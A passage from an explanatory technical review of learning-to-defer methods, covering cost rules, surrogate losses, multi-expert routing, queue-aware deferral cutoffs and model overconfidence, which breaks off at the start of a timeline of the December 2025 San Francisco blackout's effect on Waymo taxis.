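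The researchers then removed the accuracy statement and inferred each model's perceived accuracy from how often it deferred. Models appeared overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). The method is indirect, since it assumes that only perceived accuracy affects how often a model defers, and some of the models' curves were irregular. Averages could also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but for individual case types it ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

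Next, they told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost when it had the accuracy statement.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
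| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the error costs barely helped Qwen unless it also reasoned. GPT-5-mini improved with either stated costs or reasoning, and most with both. Even with both, it made the wrong choice about one time in eight, although the prompt contained every number it needed.

Fine-tuning removed nearly all of these errors. The researchers trained Qwen on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of a review. Afterwards, Qwen made the lower-cost choice almost 100% of the time, including on the film data, which it hadn't trained on.

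However, this mostly shows that the model had learned the arithmetic. Without the accuracy statement, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. Its score fell to about 84%. Even that score overstates its ability, because at extreme cost ratios almost any estimate of accuracy leads to the same choice. At a ratio of four, where the estimate matters, it made the lower-cost choice only 48% to 68% of the time. A deployed system would still need a good estimate of its own accuracy from somewhere else. The study also assumes that costs are fixed and known.

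Stating a penalty works even less well when a model has to judge its own accuracy. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a set number of points, which they varied from 1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time at every penalty, even on tests where they got more than 10% of questions wrong.

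Giving the model a cutoff instead of a penalty may help, because it then doesn't have to work out the cutoff itself. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, abstained more as the stated confidence cutoff rose. But it gave its own confidence too little weight, as a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a two-thirds-point rise in the cutoff.

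Newer models still respond unevenly to instructions about risk. Lei and colleagues asked four models to consider how much harm a mistake might do before answering. The overall score rose by 0.14 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.10 for MiMo V2.5, but by only about 0.01 for GPT-5.6 Luna and less for Qwen3.7 Plus. A simpler hint about refusing raised all four models' scores by 0.07 to 0.13.

Mohamadi and colleagues had more success when they put the penalty into training. On a set of hard mathematics problems, raising it from 0 to 10 cut a small model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while the share of questions it declined rose from almost none to 34%. But they trained a separate model for each penalty. When they trained a single model to use a penalty stated in the prompt, it adjusted in the right direction but only weakly. A system whose error costs change from case to case therefore can't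 yet rely on the language model to apply them, so it makes sense to apply them in ordinary software.

### Supplying the costs at the time of use

Elkan's advice to learn probabilities first and apply costs later can also cover the human. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, use past records to train a model of outcomes. For each case and each possible action, such as letting the machine decide or asking a person, the model predicts the probability of each combination of final decision and correct answer. It also accounts for how people's answers change with what the system shows them. When a case arrives, the operator supplies the error cost and the review cost, and the software picks the action with the lowest expected total. The outcome model doesn't need retraining when the costs change.

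In the payment example, the outcome model would supply the 2% chance of fraud and the reviewer's two error rates. Suppose reviews become scarce over a holiday weekend and the operator raises the price of a review from $5 to $12. Deferring the $4,000 transfer now costs $20.39 and blocking it costs $19.60, so the system blocks it. When the price comes down again, the system goes back to deferring.

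The outcome model needs to estimate each policy's average cost accurately, but it can be wrong about individual cases. If every estimate is within ε of the true average cost, and no alternative has a lower estimate than the policy in use, then that policy's true average cost is at most 2ε above that of the best policy. Gao and colleagues prove that enough past data can make the estimates this accurate, provided the records include every possible action often enough and the mix of cases doesn't change.

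The guarantee assumes that the error cost depends only on the decision and the correct answer, though the review cost may vary from case to case. It therefore covers a switch from one set of error costs to another, but does not directly cover a stream of payments that each have their own error cost. A designer could still enter each payment's amount into the calculation, but would need to test how well that works.

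Gao and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays that radiologists had assessed with and without AI help. The table shows the average score on 65 test images after subtracting the review cost. A score of 1 means complete confidence in the right diagnosis every time.

| Condition | Review cost | Images sent to a radiologist | Method | Machine alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
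| Airspace opacity | 0 | 94% | 0.795 | 0.697 | 0.771 |
| | 0.02 | 54% | 0.763 | 0.697 | 0.751 |
| | 0.05 | 8% | 0.716 | 0.697 | 0.721 |
| | 0.10 | 0% | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.671 |
| Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 0 | 78% | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.743 |
| | 0.02 | 2% | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.723 |
| | 0.05 | 0% | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.693 |
| | 0.10 | 0% | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.643 |

As intended, the same trained model sent fewer images to radiologists as reviews became more expensive. The gains in quality are less clear. Gao and colleagues compared the method with the best single action for all images of both conditions, and it did at least as well at every review cost. But a simple case list could have given each condition its own action. For cardiomediastinal abnormalities, the method never beat the machine alone. For airspace opacity, it beat both fixed choices only at the two lowest review costs. This comparison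 slightly favors the case list, because the best entry for each condition is known only in hindsight, and 65 images are too few for a firm conclusion.

In a test on house prices, the method reduced the average error from 13.4% to 10.5%, but it used human revisions in fewer than 3% of cases. Most of the gain came from choosing between the person's first estimate and those of two AI models. The human revisions in this test were also simulated. The main results for both tasks vary only the review cost, so they don't show how well the method adapts to new error costs.

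### Limits on two kinds of error

Users who can't or won't put a number on how bad each kind of error is can instead limit how often each may happen. *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to conversations in which a person proposes some possible answers, the AI replies with its own list, and the two may go back and forth several times. The AI can leave out a correct answer that the person already had, or fail to supply one that the person had missed. A doctor who worries most about being talked out of a correct diagnosis can set a strict limit on the first error and a looser one on the second. The AI only gives advice here, since the person makes every final decision, but the same two errors matter in deferral.

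The system controls the length of the AI's lists with two thresholds, one for answers the person has proposed and one for the rest. After each case, once the correct answer is known, it adjusts them:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (error − limit)

Here "error" is 1 if that kind of error happened and 0 if not, η sets the size of the adjustment, and the threshold can't go below zero. Suppose the limit is 5% and η is 0.1. An error raises the threshold by 0.095, which lets more answers onto future lists, and each case without an error lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen cases without an error cancel out one with an error, so in the long run errors can't exceed about 5% of cases. After T cases, the error rate is at most the limit plus (1 + η)/(ηT), or 6.1% after 1,000 cases. The proof makes no assumptions about how people behave or which cases arrive.

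Noorani and colleagues tested the system with 50 people who counted shapes in briefly shown images. With one version of the assistant, people who began with the right answer abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the AI's lists included it and 35.3% of the time when the lists omitted it. Harder images may explain part of that gap. Comparing versions of the assistant is fairer because the researchers randomly assigned people to them. People abandoned correct answers more often when the limit on how often the lists could omit those answers was 30% than when it was 5%.

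These limits are weaker than they may sound. They apply to all cases, so if a person starts with the right answer in only 10% of them, a 5% limit allows the AI to leave it out in half of that 10%. The system can also meet both limits by listing nearly every possible answer, which wouldn't help anyone. It needs to learn the correct answer after every case, which many deferral systems never do for the cases the machine keeps. Each error counts the same, whatever its cost, so a fraud team would still have to set separate limits for small purchases and large transfers.

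## Training a system to know when the human will do better

The common predefined rules all leave out q, the reviewer's chance of being right on a particular case. Learned deferral gets information about q from past cases that a human also decided. In the earlier example, a trained deferral rule could learn to defer the slang post and keep the medical claim, which no confidence cutoff can do.

### What goes in and what comes out

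Each training record contains a description of the case, the correct answer and the human's decision. For a moderation system, these might be the text of a post, the verdict of an expert panel and the decision of one ordinary reviewer. Training produces a classifier, which can answer any case, and a deferral rule, which sends each case to the classifier or to the human.

Training looks for the pair with the lowest *loss*, a number that measures how badly the system does. If every error counts as 1 and each review costs a fee c, the loss on one record is:

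- if the machine keeps the case: 1 if the classifier is wrong, 0 if it is right
- if the machine defers it: 1 if the human is wrong, 0 if the human is right, plus c

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $40, c is 2/40, or 0.05. The pair with the lowest possible average loss follows the earlier cost rule and defers when q − p is greater than c. The designer doesn't have to estimate q separately, because the records already include the human's errors.

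Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the method in *Predict Responsibly* and tested it on US court records by predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Their "judge" was a small neural network that, unlike the machine, was told whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. To make this judge unreliable, they reversed about 30% of its predictions for defendants below the average age. The judge was then less accurate overall than the machine, but the best of the trained systems were still more accurate than either, because they passed the judge more cases involving older defendants and fewer involving younger ones. The size of the gain means little for real courts, since no real judge knows in advance who will commit a violent crime.

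### A loss that a computer can minimise

Training a neural network usually involves many small changes to its weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss above gives no such direction, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves every decision, and so the loss, unchanged. When a decision does flip, the loss jumps. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute called a "surrogate loss".

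Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, built one by treating deferral as an extra label. A network that chooses between "violation" and "no violation" gets a third output, "defer", and the three probabilities add up to 1. The system takes whichever option has the highest probability. Without a review fee, the substitute loss on one record is:

−log P(correct label) − [human right] × log P(defer)

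The bracket is 1 if the human was right on that record and 0 otherwise. The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. The second raises the probability of deferring on the kinds of case the human gets right. A more general version gives each option a weight that falls as its cost rises, which allows for fees and for some errors being worse than others.

A substitute loss is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions leads to the same decisions as minimising the true loss. Mozannar and Sontag prove that their loss is consistent by finding the probabilities that minimise it for one kind of case. If label y is correct with probability η<sub>y</sub>, the loss is lowest when that label gets probability η<sub>y</sub>/(1 + q) and "defer" gets q/(1 + q). "Defer" therefore gets the highest probability exactly when q is greater than p, the largest η<sub>y</sub>.

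Suppose 70% of posts of some kind break the rules and reviewers judge 80% of them correctly. Training should then give "violation" a probability of 39%, "no violation" 17% and "defer" 44%, so the system passes these posts to reviewers. If reviewers were right only 60% of the time, "violation" would get 44% and "defer" 38%, and the system would judge the posts itself.

The loss that Madras and colleagues used isn't consistent. When Mozannar and Sontag tried their own version of it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training pictures fell towards zero while the human's stayed the same, so training increasingly favoured keeping every case.

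A simpler method is also consistent, so consistency is not enough to choose between the two. The simpler method trains an ordinary classifier and a second model that predicts whether the human will be right. It passes the decision to the human when the second model's confidence in the human is higher than the classifier's confidence in its own answer. Mozannar and Sontag compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with a simulated human who knew some kinds of object perfectly and guessed at random on the rest. With the full training set, their method was about 1 percentage point more accurate on average. With only 2,000 training pictures and a human who knew five kinds, its accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for the simpler method. The two methods did about equally well on a set of 24,783 tweets, some of them hateful or offensive, again with simulated reviewers.

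The experiment with tweets also showed that a team can treat groups less equally than either of its members does. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. For a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups, the gap was 3 points. Combining the two with the simpler method raised the gap to 45 points, and Mozannar and Sontag's own method didn't reduce it significantly. A loss that counts only total errors does nothing to prevent this. Madras and colleagues add a penalty for differences in error rates between groups, and the designer can choose how much weight to give it relative to accuracy.

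### A classifier that is better for the team and worse alone

Researchers can train the classifier and the deferral rule together, or take a finished classifier and train only the rule. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) calls these the single-stage and two-stage approaches. CoDoC, a medical system described later, uses the two-stage approach.

Only joint training can change what the classifier is good at. Suppose 60 of 100 posts are political and 40 contain slang, and the classifier is too small to learn both kinds well. The table shows how many posts each decision-maker gets right.

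| | 60 political posts | 40 slang posts | Alone | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 54 | 24 | 78 | |
| Generalist classifier | 48 | 28 | 76 | 82 |
| Specialist classifier | 30 | 38 | 68 | 92 |

In both teams, the reviewer handles the political posts and the machine handles the slang posts. The specialist does no better than a coin flip on political posts, but this doesn't hurt the team because the specialist never decides them. Ordinary training would select the generalist because it scores 8 points higher alone, even though its team scores 10 points lower.

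The advantage of joint training comes from the model's limits. Mozannar and Sontag show that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the ideal classifier is the same with or without a human. The case for it should therefore weaken as models improve, unless training data are scarce.

### A perfect pair that is hard to find

Consistency concerns all possible functions, but a real model can represent only some of them. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied the simplest case, in which both the classifier and the deferral rule are linear. A linear classifier answers "yes" if a weighted sum of the case's features is above zero. When there is no human to defer to and a perfect linear classifier exists, the standard method of linear programming finds one quickly.

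Adding a human makes the problem much harder. Suppose some linear classifier and linear deferral rule would together make no errors. Mozannar and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can reliably find a pair with an error rate even slightly below the 50% of a coin flip. (An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) The proof assumes that the classes of computational problem called NP and RP are different, as most complexity theorists believe.

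The argument starts from the known difficulty of learning a rule that answers "yes" only when two linear tests both pass. If the human always answers "no", a perfect team defers whenever the first test fails and otherwise lets the classifier apply the second test. A fast way to find good teams would therefore also be a fast way to learn such rules.

The theorem covers the worst case, and many real datasets may be easier. Mozannar and colleagues also provide an exact method for linear pairs. It gives each training record two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the system defers it and one for whether the classifier gets it wrong. A commercial solver then searches for the weights that minimize the team's errors.

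They tested the exact method on 1,000 artificial records with a simulated human, who was wrong on 40% of the cases that the ideal rule would leave to the AI and 10% of those it would pass to the human. The method's error rate was 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method and a lowest achievable rate of 7.5%. It presumably didn't reach 7.5% because the weights that fit 1,000 records best aren't quite the best for new cases. The search is too slow for large datasets.

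For those, Mozannar and colleagues propose another substitute loss:

−2 log(P(correct label) + [human right] × P(defer))

Suppose the human is right on a record and the system gives "defer" a probability of 98%, the correct label 1% and the wrong label 1%. Deferring is a good choice here, and the new loss is only 0.02. The 2020 loss is 4.63, because it penalises the system for giving the correct label a low probability. It therefore pushes the classifier to fit cases that the human will handle. The new loss cut the error rate in the artificial test to 17.8%. If a perfect pair exists, that pair minimises the new loss, but training can get stuck before reaching it.

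Mozannar and colleagues couldn't establish whether their new loss was also consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) presents losses that have both properties for a single expert, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) addresses the same problem for several experts.

On five datasets with real human decisions, the new loss did about as well as the best earlier method on each, so the large differences seen in the artificial test didn't appear here. The teams often beat both the human alone and the classifier alone. But for two of the datasets, hateful tweets and chest X-rays, the "human" was one annotator picked at random from the group whose consensus served as the correct answer. This probably overstates the human's accuracy, because the annotator's own opinion helped decide what was correct.

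### Several experts, and experts who change

With several experts, the network has one "defer" output for each, and the system picks the option with the lowest expected loss, including the fee for any expert it consults. Montreuil's thesis also develops methods that send a case to several of the best experts at once. These methods normally assume that the same experts are always available and equally reliable, which isn't true of people who work shifts and get tired.

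*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose team can change while it is running. For each case, the system chooses from whoever is available and learns only whether that choice was right. To keep learning about options it seldom picks, it sometimes chooses at random. In one version, the chance of a random choice starts at 50% and falls to 10% by the 1,000th case and 1% by the millionth. Under several technical assumptions, the system's average shortfall compared with the best fixed linear rule shrinks towards zero, and the upper limit on that shortfall roughly halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold.

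In the main test, the system sorted 100,000 Reuters news stories into four topics with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert at first knew two topics and guessed on the others, but their knowledge later shifted to different topics. The system's accuracy rose as it learned which expert to ask.

Random choices do little harm when sorting news, but would be hard to justify when they could send a patient's case to the wrong doctor. The method also requires feedback on whether the machine was right on the cases it kept, which is usually unavailable in moderation. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a more realistic setting in which a language model's answers are fixed and the system learns only from cases that a human has reviewed, after a delay. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies experts whose reliability changes.

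### Buying advice for an expert, or correcting the answer

More information may help an expert do better, but it can also cost money. Suppose an error costs $40 and two fraud analysts each cost $2 per case. The junior analyst is wrong 20% of the time alone but 5% of the time with the customer's device records, which cost $1 to fetch. The senior analyst is wrong 10% of the time with or without the records. Without them, the senior analyst is the better choice, with an expected cost of $6 per case compared with $10 for the junior analyst. But fetching the records and giving the case to the junior analyst lowers the expected cost to $5.

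Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a system to choose an expert and the advice to give that expert together. They show that an obvious approach, which multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice, can pick the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert has an expected cost of 0.10 alone and 0.90 with advice, while the second has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The system should use the first expert without advice. But one version of the multiplied loss scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two costs and prefers the lower score. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the system picks the second because the first expert's score includes the high cost of advice it shouldn't use. Their method avoids this by estimating the error rate of every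 combination of expert and advice, adding the known fees and choosing the combination with the lowest total.

An inaccurate expert can also be useful if the errors are predictable. A forecaster who is always three degrees too high becomes accurate once the system subtracts three. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), the system learns such corrections while deciding which experts are worth consulting. Early on, an expert may look bad only because the correction is still poor. If the system then stops consulting that expert, it never collects the data to improve the correction. The method therefore adds a bonus for experts it is still uncertain about, so that it keeps consulting them for longer.

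Neither method's tests on real data involved people, and the table shows what the tests used instead. Costs combine prediction errors and fees, in units that differ between tasks.

| Method | Task | "Experts" | Cost with the method | Cost with a rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying advice | Checking factual claims | Three language models | 0.576 | 0.584 |
| Buying advice | Detecting payment fraud | Three small classifiers | 0.253 | 0.258 |
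| Correcting answers | Temperatures in Melbourne | Simulated sensors | 4.49 | 4.61 |
| Correcting answers | Weather in Jena | Four statistical models | 3.73 | 4.02 |
| Correcting answers | Weather in Delhi | Three statistical models | 2.59 | 2.64 |

The savings range from about 1% to 7%. The corrections are compared with the best of seven methods that use the expert's answer unchanged. Human experts may behave differently from these stand-ins. A forecaster who found out about the three-degree correction might start forecasting lower, whereas a sensor doesn't react when software corrects its readings. Correction also turns the human into an adviser, because the system makes the final decision.

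### A human decision for every training case

Researchers use simulated experts largely because records of real human decisions are scarce. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, argue in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that most organisations can't supply the records that learned deferral needs. In their main example, analysts see about 5% of purchases. Out of 100,000 purchases, the analysts would normally make 5,000 decisions, but standard training needs 100,000. A method that models each of ten analysts separately would need a million.

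The records must also contain enough human mistakes. Mozannar and his co-authors proved limits on the system's possible error in 2020 and 2023, and part of each limit shrinks only as the number of human mistakes in the data grows. If a reviewer is right 99% of the time, 10,000 records contain only about 100 mistakes that the system can use to learn where that reviewer goes wrong.

One way to handle missing human decisions is to predict them. Mozannar and Sontag had human decisions for about 5,000 pictures and none for another 50,000. The "human" was a typical online worker, simulated from about fifty real people's labels for each picture. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict which pictures this worker would get wrong, then used its predictions for the rest. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.2% for the worker alone. The simpler method of comparing confidence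 reached 95.1%, so it was no better than asking the worker every time.

Unlike those 5,000 pictures, the purchases that fraud analysts see are not a random sample. If analysts have only reviewed purchases that the model was unsure about, their records contain no evidence of how well they would spot a fraud that looks ordinary, so any filled-in decision for such a purchase is a guess. Leitão and colleagues point out that a learned system has the same problem when it needs updating, because its own deferral rule has determined which cases humans see. DeCCaF, a later method covered in the next section, needs only one analyst's decision per case, but that doesn't make the reviewed cases a random sample.

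Sending analysts some purchases at random would remove it, but would require many reviews. At the fraud rate in the card data described earlier, 1,000 random reviews would include fewer than two frauds, and seeing how analysts handle 100 frauds would take about 58,000 reviews. Slipping old purchases with known outcomes into the queue would take less work. This can test analysts on any type of past fraud, but not on new types.

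Leitão and colleagues also object to joint training. A specialist classifier can't advise analysts on the cases it defers, because it never learned to handle them. It also makes the system less reliable when analysts are unavailable. In the example above, the specialist gets 68 posts right without the reviewer, compared with 76 for the generalist. Leitão and colleagues recommend training a general classifier first and the deferral rule afterwards.

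How much this matters depends on how often the reviewer is away. In the example, the specialist is still better on average unless the reviewer is absent more than 56% of the time. A designer could also keep the generalist as a backup and switch to it during absences. As a compromise, Mozannar and colleagues propose mixing the ordinary classifier loss into theirs, so that the classifier keeps learning from deferred cases.

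### Outcomes that depend on the decision

In many settings, nobody learns the correct answer for some cases. A bank that declines a purchase can't find out whether the purchase was fraudulent, and a court that refuses bail can't find out whether the defendant would have been rearrested. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Standard learned deferral can't use these cases, because it needs the correct answer to determine whether the human was right.

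*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) replaces the correct answer with a reward, such as the profit from whatever the human did. Suppose a marketer sent coupons to 20 of 100 similar customers, and 6 of those 20 bought something. Each customer had a 20% chance of getting a coupon, so the method counts each one who got it as five customers and estimates 30 purchases if everyone got a coupon. Of the 80 customers without coupons, 8 bought something, which scales up to 10 purchases if no one got a coupon. The marketer's actual choices led to 14 purchases. A machine that sent everyone in this group a coupon should therefore do better than the marketer, so the system would keep these cases rather than pass them to the marketer.

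For each past case, the system compares the human's reward, minus the cost of the human's time, with a similar estimate of the machine's reward. It can train the machine's policy and the deferral rule together or one after the other. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues tested the method on datasets with real and simulated human decisions and reported that the combined system did better than either the human or the algorithm alone.

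One of the two main conditions for a valid estimate is that people had some chance of taking each action in every kind of case. If the marketer never sent coupons to a certain group, nobody can tell from the records what coupons would have done there. In such cases, the researchers suggest assuming that the action people never took is the worse one. That is sensible if people avoided the action because of their expertise, but if they avoided it because of a shared prejudice, the system will learn the prejudice.

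The other condition is that the records include everything that influenced both the human's choice and the outcome. Suppose the marketer sent coupons to customers who had just phoned to ask about a product, but the records omit the calls. Those customers might have bought it anyway, so the estimate would overstate the coupon's effect. This condition conflicts with one of the main reasons for deferring to people, which is that they often know things the machine doesn't. The method is therefore safest when the human uses the same information as the machine but judges it better.

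Random decisions would solve both problems, because chance alone would determine who gets which action. A shop can send coupons at random, and a bank may be willing to approve a few suspicious purchases to see what happens. But a court can't reasonably release defendants at random to find out who reoffends, so in such settings a learned deferral rule must rely on assumptions that can't be tested with the records it learned from.

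## When there are more deferred cases than people to decide them

Most of the rules described so far assign a fixed penalty to each review, as if a reviewer were always free. When reviewers are busy, deferring one case makes others wait, so the penalty should rise as the queue gets longer. A case is then worth deferring only if it needs the reviewer's time more than the other waiting cases do.

### A two-hour surge

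Suppose ten reviewers can decide 300 cases an hour in total, and the machine normally defers 200 an hour. Then a new slang term spreads, the machine's confidence drops on many posts at once, and deferrals rise to 900 an hour. After two hours, 1,200 cases are waiting, which is four hours of work even if no more arrive. If deferrals then go back to 200 an hour, the queue shrinks by only 100 an hour and takes twelve hours to clear.

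One more case added at the peak waits four hours. It also takes 12 seconds of the team's time, which delays each of the 2,400 cases that arrive over the next twelve hours by the same amount, or eight hours in total. If an hour of waiting costs $0.50 per case, these 12 hours of waiting add $6 to the $2 cost of the review. In the earlier example, with a $40 error and a reviewer who is right 92% of the time, the confidence cutoff should therefore drop from 87% to 72%.

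The first case of the surge causes even more delay. It doesn't wait itself, but it adds a total of 14 hours to the waits of the 4,200 cases that arrive before the queue clears. A rule based only on the current queue length will therefore defer too many cases early in a surge.

If cases can't wait, the cost of a review depends on what else the reviewer could be doing. With 900 cases and time to review 300, the designer should rank them by how much a review would save per minute and defer the top 300. If reviewing the next case on the list would have saved $15, a review in effect costs $15, regardless of the reviewer's wages. The capacity cutoff described earlier also adjusts to demand, but it ranks cases only by confidence.

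A surge like this is hard to predict from ordinary days because deferrals aren't independent. Suppose 10,000 posts arrive every hour and each has a 2% chance of being deferred. If deferrals were independent, their number would average 200 an hour with a standard deviation of 14, so it would almost never reach 250, and a team that can handle 300 would seem more than large enough. But one new slang term can raise the chance of deferral to 9% across the whole stream, which produces 900 deferrals an hour.

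### Sharing cases among analysts with limited time

When a team has several experts, the system also has to decide who gets each case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, present a method called DeCCaF that does this within a limit on each person's workload. The method has five steps:

1. Train a classifier to estimate the chance that a case is fraud.
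2. Train a second model to predict whether a particular analyst will decide a particular case correctly. Each past case needs a decision from only one analyst, because a single model covers the whole team and can apply what it learns about one analyst to the others.
3. In training both models, give more weight to cases where an error costs more.
4. Collect a batch of new cases, such as a day's worth, and enter how many each analyst can take.
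5. For every case, choose between accepting it, rejecting it and sending it to a named analyst, so that the total expected number of correct decisions is as high as the workload limits allow.

The last step uses *constraint programming*, in which software searches for the best combination of choices that stays within fixed limits. The table shows why it helps to consider the whole batch at once. It gives two analysts' chances of being right on two cases, when each analyst has time for only one case.

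| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 60% |

A system that takes the cases in order gives case 1 to A, who is slightly better at it, and then has to give case 2 to B. The expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving case 1 to B and case 2 to A raises it to 1.80. Because the workload limits apply only at step 4, a manager can change them every day without retraining anything.

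The published formula has a weakness when error costs differ, because it adds up the cost-weighted chances of a correct decision as if a gain in that chance mattered equally on every case. At the main cost ratio in the tests, a one-point gain is worth about seven times as much on an application with a 50% chance of fraud as on one with a 2% chance.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of a million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, 1.1% of them fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, which nine synthetic analysts and a classifier then decided, each taking roughly a tenth. DeCCaF trained on about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. The table gives the average cost per 100 flagged applications, where one missed fraud counts as 1. The main comparison is with a learned method that sends each case to the best-scoring analyst who still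 has time.

| Honest applications flagged | Cost of a missed fraud, in wrongful rejections | Random assignment | Rival learned method | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cut of 8.4% in the cost of errors. They don't say what they compared DeCCaF with, but the figure is close to its average gap with the rival method. The average cut compared with random assignment is about 13%. In the first row, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. When a missed fraud cost 88 times as much as a wrongful rejection, the second model was slightly worse than chance at ranking how likely the analysts were to be right.

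Synthetic analysts can't show how well the method would work with real ones. A formula produced their mistakes from the application's details and the first model's score, both of which the second model can learn from. Real analysts also make mistakes for reasons that no record contains. They get tired, may rush when the queue is long, and take much longer on some cases than others. They also react to the system. Alves and colleagues warn that the system might send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose measured accuracy would then fall. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare analysts fairly and the system gets fresh training data.

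### A cutoff that moves with the queue

DeCCaF limits how many cases each person gets but doesn't penalize waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, an October 2026 paper from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, adds a penalty for it. In its model, a language model answers one question per round, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue for expert review. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. The experts finish a review in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight questions.

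The best policy compares the expected cost of an error with the *marginal cost of deferral*, which is the review fee plus the extra future cost of making the queue longer by one. Without a queue, the system should defer when the model's chance of being right is below 75%. In the final round, when no more questions will arrive, the paper's formulas give these cutoffs:

| Questions already waiting | Defer if the chance of being right is below |
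|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 7 | 9% |

With seven questions waiting, the system should accept an answer that is probably wrong, because a review would cost more than the likely error.

The system can estimate the language model's accuracy at each level of confidence only from questions that an expert has reviewed, so a few lucky answers can make the estimate too high. Suppose the model is right half the time at some level, but its first three reviewed answers are all correct. A system that uses the average will estimate 100% accuracy, stop deferring at that level and never get the reviews that would correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, uses a cautious estimate, near the bottom of the range of accuracies that fit the reviews so far. Levels with few reviews therefore get lower estimates, and the system tends to keep deferring questions at those levels until it has more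 reviews.

The guarantee limits *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best policy that knows the true accuracies and faces the same queue. Over T questions and K levels of confidence, regret grows at most in proportion to √(KT), apart from a logarithmic factor. The limit on average regret per question therefore roughly halves each time the number of questions quadruples. If the accuracies aren't too close to the cutoffs, total regret grows only with the logarithm of T. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better in general.

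In the experiments, small Qwen models answered 100,000 questions from two sets of mathematics problems and one set of medical exam questions. Confidence was the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. On the mathematics problems, agreement helped predict accuracy, and a simple rule that treated it as the probability of being correct did about as well as KL-PBD. On the medical questions, agreement was almost no help in predicting accuracy unless all 20 answers matched, and even then the larger model was right only 79% of the time. The simple rule's regret on these questions was 20 to 65 times that of the best version of KL-PBD. Taking the queue into account generally helped a lot when reviews were slow, and made no difference when experts could answer at once.

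The tests used answer keys in place of human experts, so the answers were never wrong and hard questions took no longer than easy ones. The model also assumes that each question is independent of the last, so it can represent a team that is always short of time, but not a sudden event that lowers the machine's confidence on every question at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

Such an event hit Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also caused a spike in these requests, and cars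 that had sent one waited in place until someone answered.

The timeline below combines a regulatory filing by Waymo (2026) with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark, and the cars have no notable trouble |
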